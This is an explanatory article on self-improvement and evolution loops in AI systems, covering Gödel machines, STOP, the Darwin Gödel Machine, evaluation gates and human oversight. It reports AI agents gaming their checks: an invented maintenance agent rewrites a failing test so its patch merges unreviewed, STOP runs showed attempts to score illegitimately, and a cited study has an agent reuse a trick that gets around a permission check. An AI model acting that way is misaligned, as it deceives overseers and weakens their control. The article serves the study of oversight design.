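# Self-improvement loops and evolution loops in AI systems: how to detect them and when they need human review

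## The parts of a pipeline that an AI system can change

Self-improvement in AI is a process in which a system changes the things that determine how well it works and keeps the changes that seem to help. For decades the subject was almost entirely theoretical. It became practical once language models could write working software, because most of what surrounds a language model in a modern product is also software, including the instructions it receives and the tests its work has to pass. A system with permission to edit a company's code can often edit those instructions and tests too.

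The process is a self-improvement loop when it repeats and the changes from one round shape those in the next. A related process, the evolution loop, keeps a population of candidate programs and produces new candidates from the ones it selects. Whether a pipeline (the chain of steps from a first draft of a change to running software) contains either loop depends on which parts the system can change and on who or what approves those changes.

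### Where the idea came from

The argument that machines might design their own successors goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people needed to make. Good left a lot open, including how big each step would be. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, that he also gave no mechanism.

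A mechanism arrived with Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program with two parts, one that deals with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function *u*, which measures the reward the machine can expect from now on. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs about them, until it has proved this for one of them:

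*u*(run the rewrite now) > *u*(leave the code as it is and keep searching)

Then the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side already accounts for every rewrite the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes is also better than waiting for a better one, at least relative to the axioms. The machine can even change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

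These proofs are hard to get. Schmidhuber pointed out that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that a machine with realistic resources also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Proofs are even harder to get for systems built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites itself without requiring proofs, and calls it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. Even a tool that seems clearly useful to a coding system, such as the paper's example of a program for running tests, has effects that depend on the model's training and on the task, and a tool tuned for one setup can confuse the system in another. Nobody has a set of axioms that would let them work out these effects in advance, so researchers make the change and then score the altered system on a batch of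 tasks.

This gives much weaker assurance than a proof, because a test covers only the tasks that somebody chose, while a proof covers everything the axioms allow. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes an intermediate approach. It replaces the proof with a statistical certificate that caps the probability of accepting even one change that fails to improve the system, over the whole sequence of changes. The cap holds only for the objective under test and only if the confirmation tests are valid. The method also requires extra testing and misses some improvements.

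### Model, harness, agent

The model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. By itself, a language model takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing between calls. An agent is a language model that runs repeatedly with tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes the same distinction and does not count a bare model that someone calls once as an agent.

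The harness is everything in an agent apart from the model, including the prompts, tools, memory, stopping rules, and the orchestration code that determines what happens next. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" became popular in early 2026 through a series of engineering posts from the software company LangChain. Anthropic's documentation, for example, describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The terminology is not settled, and Ren and colleagues prefer "scaffold". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) also distinguishes an agent's harness from a "test harness", an older programming term for the machinery that runs tests.

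Ren and colleagues write the agent as a pair, *A* = (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the harness. They split Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The notation is useful because an update can change either θ or Σ alone, and the two kinds of update have little in common in practice.

Changing the weights, θ, takes a training run, with data and a lot of computing, and can alter the model's behaviour on every task at once. The agent usually contributes indirectly. Its runs produce examples or ratings, and a separate training procedure uses those to produce new weights. Changing the harness, Σ, can take one edit to a text file, which the agent can make itself with the tools it uses on any other file. Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. Harness changes are also easier to inspect. A reviewer sees a prompt edit as a few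 added or deleted lines and can restore the old ones with version control, the software that records each state of a codebase. New weights appear as an enormous table of altered numbers, and the reviewer can do little more than test the new model and compare it with the old one.

Harness edits can have large effects. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which edits its own codebase and whose reported score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair tasks. The model and the harness are also less separate than the formula suggests. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on an account by the OpenAI engineer Gabriel Chua, notes that OpenAI trains its Codex models specifically for the Codex harness. If so, an edit to that harness may put the model in conditions it wasn't trained for,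 which makes the effect harder to predict from the text of the edit.

### From proposal to deployment

An evaluator turns a candidate change into a score or a verdict. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model acting as judge, or a person. Someone has to choose an evaluator before "better" has a definite meaning in a self-improving system. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators without one.

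An evaluator is easy to overlook when it is a person. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism Schmidhuber made in 1987, attribute its practical success largely to the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

The gate is the step that accepts a proposed change, rejects it or holds it for review. It is separate from the evaluator, which might report that a change passes 94 of 100 tests. The gate then applies a rule to that result, such as requiring at least 95 passes or holding any change with fewer than 100 until an engineer reviews it. Two companies with identical tests can therefore run very different pipelines.

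*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a change is proposed, tested and adopted. An editor, a language model in the paper's experiments, starts from an existing program (the parent) and writes two revised versions (the children) per round. A gate runs the required tests on the children and on the incumbent, the version now running. A ranking rule then picks the next incumbent from the programs that pass, for instance the one that is cheapest to run. Designers must decide separately what happens if no program passes. The paper's "keep rule" leaves the incumbent in place, even though it has just failed the same tests. The alternatives are rollback, which replaces the incumbent with an earlier version, and a pause until some version passes.

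Which program runs and which one is edited next are also separate choices. Zhang and colleagues had language models optimise small programs that must check permissions before acting, in 72 independent histories. After four rounds, the researchers changed how permissions worked, so that some programs with a perfect record now acted without authorisation. In one arrangement, only the parent (the program to be edited next) had to pass the new tests. No unsafe program served as a parent after that, but 132 of the 432 deployed versions they counted were unsafe, the same number as without the new tests. In another, only the deployed version had to pass. Unsafe deployments fell to zero on the original test suite, although 46 of the 432 parents were unsafe. (Two of the 72 final programs were still unsafe on an independent set of tests.) Safety in operation therefore requires checking the program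 that runs, even if the program being edited has already been checked.

### Lasting changes and retries

Most of an agent's trial and error does not change the agent. For example, an agent writes a patch that fails a test, the error message goes back into the model's input, and the second patch works. The output has improved, but the agent is the same when it starts work the next day. Ren and colleagues separate the execution state, such as intermediate plans and short-term working memory, from the configuration (θ, Σ). The execution state typically disappears when the task ends. Self-improvement in their sense requires a durable change to the configuration, though that change can be reversible.

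Chen and colleagues rank changes by how long they last. A refined output lasts only for the episode, weight updates made during use last for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) shows why the difference matters by comparing two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One produces an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other saves the trick as a reusable skill, receives a high score for the task and uses the skill again in later work. A model later trained on records of that work may also learn the trick. Deleting the skill file would not remove it from that model's weights, so a harness edit may no longer be fully reversible once someone trains a model on the results.

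The harness also controls which of the agent's outputs are kept. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the system that controls what agent-written code may run, and what may persist or be promoted into future workflows. If the agent writes a script to search a folder, and the harness saves it among the tools instead of deleting it at the end of the run, the script becomes part of the agent.

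### An illustration: the overnight maintenance agent

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a codebase at OpenAI in which an agent writes both the product and the means of checking it. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line of an internal product, along with its tests, the configuration of its automatic checks, its evaluation harnesses and the first version of the file that instructs the agents. In five months, a team of three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes packaged for review). People may review these but do not have to, and few checks block a merge. Background tasks regularly scan the code for departures from the team's principles and open pull requests to fix them, most of which take under a minute to review and can merge automatically. People still set priorities and validate outcomes, and Lopopolo warns against assuming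 that the arrangement would work elsewhere without similar investment.

In a simpler, invented case, a company sells invoicing software and keeps all its code in one repository. Every night at 1 a.m., a scheduler starts a maintenance agent, which works through a list of bugs and chores until 5 a.m. The repository also contains the agent's own parts.

| File or folder | Contents | Role | What the agent may do |
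|---|---|---|---|
| `src/` | The invoicing product | Product | Edit; the change merges automatically if the checks pass |
| `tests/` | 1,200 tests of the product | Evaluator | Edit, on the same terms |
| `agent/prompt.md` | Standing instructions for every run | Harness | Edit, on the same terms |
| `agent/tools/` | Scripts for searching code, running tests and opening pull requests | Harness | Edit, on the same terms |
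| `agent/evals/` | 40 past maintenance jobs with known answers, for scoring a changed agent | Evaluator | Edit, on the same terms |
| `agent/memory.md` | Notes from earlier nights | Harness | Write directly, with no gate |
| `ci/merge.yml` | The checks that a change must pass, and the files that need a person's approval | Gate | Propose a change; an engineer must approve it |

An outside supplier holds the model's weights, and the agent can't access them. The agent can run code on an isolated test machine but has no access to customer data or the live servers. A separate job releases the merged product code at six, and at nine an engineer reads a summary of the night's changes and can roll any of them back. The gate runs every product test on each pull request, and also runs the 40 maintenance jobs if the request changes anything under `agent/`. A changed agent must solve at least as many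 of these jobs as the current one. The gate takes the tests and jobs from the pull request, so if the agent has edited a test, the gate uses the edited version. Merged changes to the agent take effect at the start of the next run.

Suppose that on Monday night the agent corrects a rounding error in `src/`. This improves the product but doesn't change the agent. On Tuesday it rewrites its code-search script, the number of solved jobs rises from 31 to 34, and the change merges. From Wednesday on, the agent uses the new script for all its work, including any further edits to its own tools. On Thursday a patch fails a product test. The agent rewrites the test so that the patch passes, and the pull request merges at 3:20, more than five hours before the engineer sees the summary.

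## What counts as a self-improvement loop

The maintenance agent's edits on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday all passed through the same gate, but only the new search script and the rewritten test affected later edits. A definition of a self-improvement loop should capture that difference. The literature has many definitions but little agreement. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected them from Good onwards and found that most of the terms appear only once. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that became common, and people use it for quite different things.

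### Four conditions

The definitions do have parts in common, and four of these parts together make a workable test. A process is a self-improvement loop if:

1. each change lasts beyond the run that produced it;
2. the changed part helps to produce or select later changes;
3. an evaluator decides which changes stay;
4. the cycle repeats, with the earlier changes in force.

The list is a synthesis, and none of the sources sets it out in this form. The requirement that changes last comes from Ren and colleagues, who write one step of self-improvement roughly like this:

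*A*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ, *E*)

*A*ₜ is the agent at step *t*, including both its model and harness. *E* is what the agent's own run produces, such as a record of what worked, a critique or a proposed edit. *U* is the rule that turns *E* into a lasting change. The evaluator comes from Chen and colleagues' definition of self-improvement.

The other two conditions are about recursion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page defines recursive self-improvement as a system improving its own architecture, training or code and then using the improved version to make further improvements. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compares this to tracing your ancestors by asking who your parents are, then who their parents are, and so on.

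The first condition excludes everything that disappears when a task ends, including nearly all retries. It is harder to apply to test-time training, which updates a model's weights during use. Many of these updates last only for the session, but some versions of the technique have a periodic "sleep" phase that moves what the system learned into its long-term weights, and those changes clearly last.

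The second condition excludes improvements to a product, and arguably much ordinary machine learning. Ren and colleagues don't count Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as self-improving, because feedback changed how it played but not its learning algorithm. But their survey does count a language model that trains on its own output, even if the training procedure is just as fixed as Samuel's. The four-condition test uses this broader standard, so a changed part has to contribute to the next change but doesn't have to be the learning algorithm.

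The test requires an evaluator, so it excludes drift, in which an agent modifies itself without any selection for improvement. The maintenance agent's ungated notes in `agent/memory.md` affect all its later work, and if nothing scores the notes or discards any, that is drift. Drift isn't necessarily safer than a self-improvement loop. Chen and colleagues cite work in which self-evolving agents lost capability and drifted away from safe behaviour without any attacker involved. A pipeline that fails the test because it has no evaluator may therefore still need attention.

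The fourth condition excludes one-off changes, such as a team asking an agent to tidy up its own instructions once, before launch. When someone inspects a live pipeline, though, it makes sense to check whether the setup allows another round. Waiting for a second round would mean finding the loop only after it had run.

### Six hard cases

| Case | Does the change last? | Does the changed part help with later changes? | Does an evaluator decide? | Does it repeat? | Self-improvement loop? |
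|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry within one run | No | Only until the run ends | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent edits its own instruction file | Yes | Yes | Only if something scores the edit | If the agent may edit again | Usually |
| Automated hyperparameter search | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retraining on the model's own outputs | Yes | Yes | Only if something filters the outputs | If there are several rounds | Yes, with a filter |
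| AI-written code that people merge | Yes | Depends on where the code goes | Yes, the reviewers | Yes | Depends on where the code goes |
| Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A retry is the easiest case. Once the agent writes down what it learned for next time, it is doing more than retrying and resembles an agent that edits its own instruction file. An agent that edits its instructions meets the first two conditions almost automatically, because it reads the file at the start of every run, including the runs in which it edits the file again. It can have a complete self-improvement loop even if the edits don't improve it. Chen and colleagues report results from SkillsBench, a benchmark for skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent loads when it needs them. Skills written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models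 produced no measurable gain.

Hyperparameters are settings that people normally choose before training a model, such as how far each training step moves the weights. An automated search trains models with many combinations of settings and keeps the combination that scores best. The winning model has no part in choosing the next settings, so the search fails the second condition. Many search programs use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so the record of scores could be seen as a changed part that influences later changes. It seems better to look at whether the thing being improved also does some of the improving, because counting the record of scores would make nearly every search with a memory a self-improvement loop, and the term would stop being useful.

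*When AI builds itself* describes a test that Anthropic runs at every model release. Anthropic gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Repeating these steps doesn't make the test a self-improvement loop, because the small model never helps Claude with the next edit and Claude itself stays the same. If an engineer copied one of the speedups into the code that trains Claude, the edit would become part of a larger loop.

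Retraining on a model's own outputs is harder to classify because the phrase covers several procedures. In STaR, a well-known method, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the reasoning that reaches the correct answer, and the model trains on what is left. The new model then repeats the process. This meets all four conditions, because the new weights last and also produce the next round's training examples. Without the filter, the model would train on whatever it wrote, and the process would fail the third condition. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model also judges its own answers, so each round of training changes the evaluator too. Even a sound evaluator doesn't guarantee progress. Chen and colleagues describe one study of repeated training on programming problems in which the model's success rate climbed and then collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero,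 although the reward came from a reliable check.

Whether AI-written code that people merge forms a self-improvement loop depends on what the code changes. A patch to an invoicing product doesn't change the agent that wrote it, but a patch to the software that trains the next model may help produce a better model, which then writes code for the model after that. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that this has been going on for years. All four conditions can hold here, with the reviewers as the evaluator, but only if "the system" means the whole laboratory, including its people, because no individual model changes itself. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes current progress similarly, as specialised tools automating routine tasks across the whole process,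 with no single entity that modifies itself. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to say first whether the system is an agent, a pipeline or a laboratory.

### STOP: a program that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a system in which the self-reference is unusually easy to see. It starts with a short program, the improver *I*. This takes a scoring function *u*, a solution *s* to some problem, and access to a language model *L*. It asks the model for several improved versions of the solution, scores them and returns the best one:

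*s′* = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)

Solutions here are pieces of code. The improver is also a piece of code, so an improver can work on it, provided there is some way to score improvers. The researchers used the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set *D* of practice tasks:

*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) × the sum of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)) over all tasks (*u*, *s*) in *D*

In each round, the current improver receives its own source code as the solution and *û* as the scoring function. What it returns is the next improver:

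*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Some of the labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, average accuracy on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Even with GPT-4, accuracy in individual runs didn't always rise from one round to the next. One reason the paper gives is that an improver that does better on the practice tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself, which *û* doesn't measure directly.

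The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, after four rounds, on five other tasks without further tuning. It beat the original on all of them. On 3-SAT, a problem of finding values that satisfy a set of logical constraints, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on a variant of the quadratic assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Because they picked a good improver for this test, the figures are better evidence of what a successful run can produce than of what a typical run produces.

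STOP meets all four conditions, even though only the harness changes. It differs from prompt optimisers such as APE and OPRO, which use a language model to write better prompts for a task. Zelikman and colleagues point out that these optimisers do not try to improve the program that organises the search. They still say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model does not change.

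Two details of STOP's design matter for oversight. First, it has no separate gate, so whatever the current improver returns becomes the next improver without any outside comparison of the two versions. Second, the limits on running time and model calls are in the description of the scoring function, which the improver reads but doesn't rewrite. The researchers had first put these limits in the improver's own prompt, but the instructions disappeared from it in later rounds, and there were attempts to get a high score illegitimately.

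### What improves, and who checks it

Systems that pass the four-condition test can still be very different from each other. Chen and colleagues place them on two axes, which they developed for a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026.

The first axis is what the system improves. This can be its behaviour while in use, including its outputs and harness (393 papers), the model's weights through a training phase (340), the evaluator (318), or the process of AI research itself (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

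The second axis is loop closure, or who validates a change. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, the system measures its own improvement, for instance with a test suite, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system produces, validates and applies its changes without human review.

Loop closure can differ between parts of the same pipeline. In the invoicing company, an engineer must approve any change to `ci/merge.yml`, so that file has a human in the loop. Edits to the agent's tools merge once automatic checks pass, and an engineer reads a summary of them at nine. The new tools take effect at the start of the next run whether or not anyone has read the summary, and the product code goes live at six, so the loop can run without a human even though the summary seems to put one on the loop. If the engineer is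 ill for a week, the loop is closed for that week without any change to the configuration.

Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the work in their survey has a human on the loop, and that closed loops are rare throughout. This is only partly reassuring, because "human on the loop" covers both someone who checks every deployment and someone who glances at a chart at the end of an experiment. Chen and colleagues also call their collection a sample, not a census, and a single annotator classified it, largely with keyword rules. More importantly, the survey can include work from inside the leading companies only if they publish it, and those companies may well have the most advanced loops.

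### Bounded and open-ended improvement

The survey mainly distinguishes self-improvement loops by their evaluator. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. It tends to converge, and outsiders can measure its progress. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, and no fixed external standard remains. Chen and colleagues call this "divergent in principle". Later versions may score well by standards that earlier versions would have failed. Zittrain similarly says that we might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", in which case its descendants could be very different after a few generations.

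Chen and colleagues count a loop as open-ended only if it has no fixed external standard. STOP is therefore bounded, even though it rewrites its own improver, because *û* stays fixed throughout and the improver can't edit it. The overnight maintenance agent is less sophisticated but counts as open-ended, because it can edit the tests that determine whether its own changes merge. The engineer who reads the summary has her own standard, but she applies it after the merge.

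Whether a loop is closed and whether it is open-ended are separate questions, though the survey mostly discusses closed loops that are open-ended and loops with human involvement that are bounded. If a system rewrites its own code but keeps only changes that pass a proof checker it can't modify, the loop is closed but bounded. It is less clear whether a loop with human involvement can be open-ended. Suppose an agent proposes new tests for itself and an engineer approves each one. Whether this is open-ended depends on whether the engineer counts as a fixed external evaluator. That seems fair if she works from a written standard, but much less so if she has come to rely on the agent's explanation of what a good test is.

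Chen and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of their axes. First, the two axes record what improves and who checks it against the current criterion, but not whether that criterion is still the right one. Second, they classify separate improvements and can't follow one system over time. A system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research methods appears in three cells, and the grid doesn't show that these were stages in one system's development. The survey's closest evidence on continuity is a failure that one of its papers calls "scientific amnesia". A company trains a model repeatedly, and the model keeps the behaviour it has learned, but no knowledge accumulates in the pipeline about how to run the next round of training better. Chen and colleagues considered continuity an open problem and did not add a third axis for it, because they knew of no measurements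 that could fill one.

### Is it already happening?

Much of the public argument about recursive self-improvement is about which definition to use. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that some observers see researchers' current use of AI as the beginnings of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as people using ordinary tools.

Anthropic reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that "we are not there yet". It presents this as the last stage of a progression that began with handwritten code and has moved through chatbots and coding agents to today's agents, which can delegate hours of work to other agents. Willison uses the term more broadly, for AI systems that "help train their successors". The Los Angeles Times reports that some AI companies count any feedback from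 AI on model improvement, while others require full autonomy.

Several writers have responded by splitting the term in two. According to Cunningham's catalogue, Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity begins to compound. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written in a personal capacity by an OpenAI employee, calls the two kinds strong and weak recursion. Weak recursion only requires a technology to be a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools were for Iron Age smiths.

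Writers also disagree about what "self" means. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues that the original idea, as Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed it in 2008, was an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Under this definition, AI systems that do research and build a different, better model are automating AI research, not improving themselves. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* similarly separates an "easy" version from a "hard" one, in which the new system keeps the memories and goals of the old one. This could matter for safety because a successor may have different goals from the system that built it.

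Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* uses finer categories. It lists five types, from productivity gains for human researchers (Type 1), through increasing autonomy with diminishing returns (Types 2 to 4), to a runaway loop (Type 5). Naam sees real progress on Types 1 and 2, no clear evidence yet of Type 3, and certainly none of Type 4. His scale combines how autonomous a loop is with how fast it accelerates. The four conditions don't include speed, so a process whose gains shrink slightly each round still counts as a loop.

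In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues also introduce a taxonomy, in their case of what they call RSI-relevant activity. They describe recursive self-improvement loosely, as AI systems contributing to their own improvement, and write about it partly as something that has yet to begin. But they find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, which many people would count as contributing to its own improvement. Their most definite finding, that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, uses a stricter standard. The word "disclosed" matters for the same reason as in the survey by Chen and colleagues.

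Whether the same case counts as recursive self-improvement can depend on the definition. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development. According to the Los Angeles Times, this means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Recursive self-improvement is clearly happening at Anthropic by Willison's definition, and would be at a much lower percentage. The case also passes the four-condition test if the laboratory counts as the system and some of the work reaches the next Claude, which then takes part in the next round. It does not meet Anthropic's own definition, and Naam notes that the company's chart shows no research tasks that AI completed autonomously. It does not meet Lermen's definition either, and still would not if Claude designed its entire successor without help.

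New evidence doesn't necessarily settle what counts as a self-improvement loop. *Iron Makes Iron* discusses a later study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. The essay treats this as good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, because people probably still specify most of the tasks. Someone who thinks compounding productivity is the main danger could agree with that assessment and still be alarmed.

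Anthropic's definition is reasonable for forecasting when people might lose control of AI development, because it describes a point at which human involvement is no longer necessary. But it is a poor guide to which pipeline changes someone should review. It would give the invoicing company no reason to stop the agent from rewriting its own tests, since the agent isn't designing a successor. Counting every AI contribution to the next model is too broad, because it would treat an autocompleted line in a training script the same way as an agent that rewrites its own evaluator.

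## What counts as an evolution loop

An evolution loop keeps many versions and can start the next edit from any of them, including one that scored badly several rounds ago. STOP and the overnight maintenance agent keep only the latest version, so each edit starts from there.

A process is an evolution loop if it keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly makes varied copies of some of them, scores the copies, and uses the scores to choose the parents of the next copies. The archive is the stored population and its scores. The vocabulary comes from biology, but the variation doesn't have to be random. In the systems below, a language model reads a program and writes a changed version, usually with some reason for the change.

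Processes that resemble evolution loops tend to lack parent selection. If a model writes ten answers to a question and returns the best one, the process has a population and a score, but the model doesn't use the winner to generate more answers. Version control at the invoicing company stores every past version of the maintenance agent, but that history is only a backup, because each night's edits start from the current version. It would become an archive if the nightly job could pick a version from three weeks ago because of its score and edit that one instead.

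Under this definition, the candidates don't have to help with the process. For example, a loop can evolve delivery routes, which play no part in finding later routes. An evolution loop is a self-improvement loop only if it also meets the other conditions for one, most importantly that the changed part helps to produce or select later changes. A self-improvement loop can work without a population, as STOP does.

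### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, use language models to evolve programs. FunSearch looks for mathematical discoveries, and AlphaEvolve for scientific and algorithmic ones more broadly. Zhang and colleagues' paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine cites both as examples of models acting as "mutation operators" that propose new solutions in code. Both systems evolve programs for an outside problem, and the language model that writes the variations stays the same as the programs improve, just as Claude stays the same in Anthropic's speed test.

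By themselves, both are evolution loops, not self-improvement loops. Chen and colleagues still cite them as evidence that parts of recursive self-improvement are now engineering practice, because they discover algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. AlphaEvolve is the harder of the two to classify because some of its results sped up the infrastructure that trains Google's models.

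This kind of speedup becomes part of a larger self-improvement loop if AlphaEvolve later writes its variations with a model trained on the faster infrastructure. A speedup from Anthropic's speed test could become part of one in the same way. Even then, the contribution could be slight, because faster training delivers the same model sooner or at lower cost. AlphaEvolve's proposals get better only if the company uses the saved time or money to build a better model.

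### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is both kinds of loop at once, because its candidates are coding agents that produce children by editing their own code. A run starts with an archive of one simple agent. This agent has a language model, a tool for running commands, and an editing tool that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration then has five steps:

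1. **Choose a parent.** The program draws an agent at random from the archive. The odds depend on the agent's score and on how many working children it already has.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software engineer.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent treats the request as an ordinary coding task, except that the codebase is its own. The edited copy is the child.
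4. **Test in stages.** On SWE-bench Verified, the child first tries 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it tries 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to another 140.
5. **Return to the archive.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. The program discards the rest.

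Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, which was a good reason not to test every weak agent on 200 tasks.

A child can join the archive even if it does worse than its parent. Its score affects only its chances of becoming a parent later. The paper calls such lower-scoring agents stepping stones, because later improvements may build on a change that lowers the score now. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. The invoicing company's gate would have rejected both, because it requires a changed agent to solve at least as many jobs as the current one. The archive's lenient condition is reasonable here because the agents run in a sandbox and none of them does real work.

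The diagnosis step also gives the loop some access to its own evaluator, because o1 receives the benchmark's hidden tests for the task along with the failed attempt. Its advice could in principle reveal the answer. The researchers inspected logs and edits by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised particular tests.

### How the archive picks a parent

The selection rule uses two numbers for each agent *i*. The first, α*ᵢ*, is the share of benchmark tasks it solved. The second, *nᵢ*, is the number of its children that can still edit code. The rule turns these into a probability *pᵢ*:

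*sᵢ* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(α*ᵢ* − 0.5)))

*hᵢ* = 1 / (1 + *nᵢ*)

*pᵢ* = *sᵢhᵢ* / (the sum of *sⱼhⱼ* over all eligible agents *j*)

The first line converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 that rises most steeply around a score of 50%. The second gives a bonus to agents the loop has explored less. The bonus is 1 for an agent with no working children, 1/2 for an agent with one and 1/3 for an agent with two. Every agent is eligible unless it has a perfect score.

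Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Score (α) | Working children (*n*) | *s* | *h* | *s* × *h* | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 11% |

A has the highest score, but B is more than twice as likely to be the next parent, because the loop has already produced four working children from A and none from B. If A had no children, the chances would be 61% for A, 33% for B and 6% for C. Once B has a working child, its weight halves. C's chance shrinks as the archive grows but never reaches zero, so the loop can choose it as a parent at any point in the run.

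### How much each loop contributes

The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 50.0% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The best verified open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a 50-task sample, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate because when a program picks the highest scorer out of dozens of agents on 50 tasks, some of that agent's lead is likely to be luck.

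The changes behind these gains are fairly ordinary software engineering. The agents gained an editing tool that could view specific lines and replace specific strings. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. One edit made the agent check its patch and try again if the patch was empty or changed only test files.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, versions of the system with one part removed, that partly separate the two loops. In one version, the original agent makes every edit, so the population evolves but improved agents never make the later edits. Another has no archive, and each child replaces its parent as long as it can still edit code. A third, "greedy" version keeps the archive but always chooses the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

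| Version | Evolution loop? | Self-improvement loop? | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | No | No | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | Yes | No | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | No | Yes, with a minimal evaluator | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy parent selection | Yes | Yes | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | Yes | Yes | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Roughly three-fifths of the DGM's gain could be achieved without self-improvement. When the original agent made all the edits, the score rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and by 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. Self-editing without an archive produced almost no gain.

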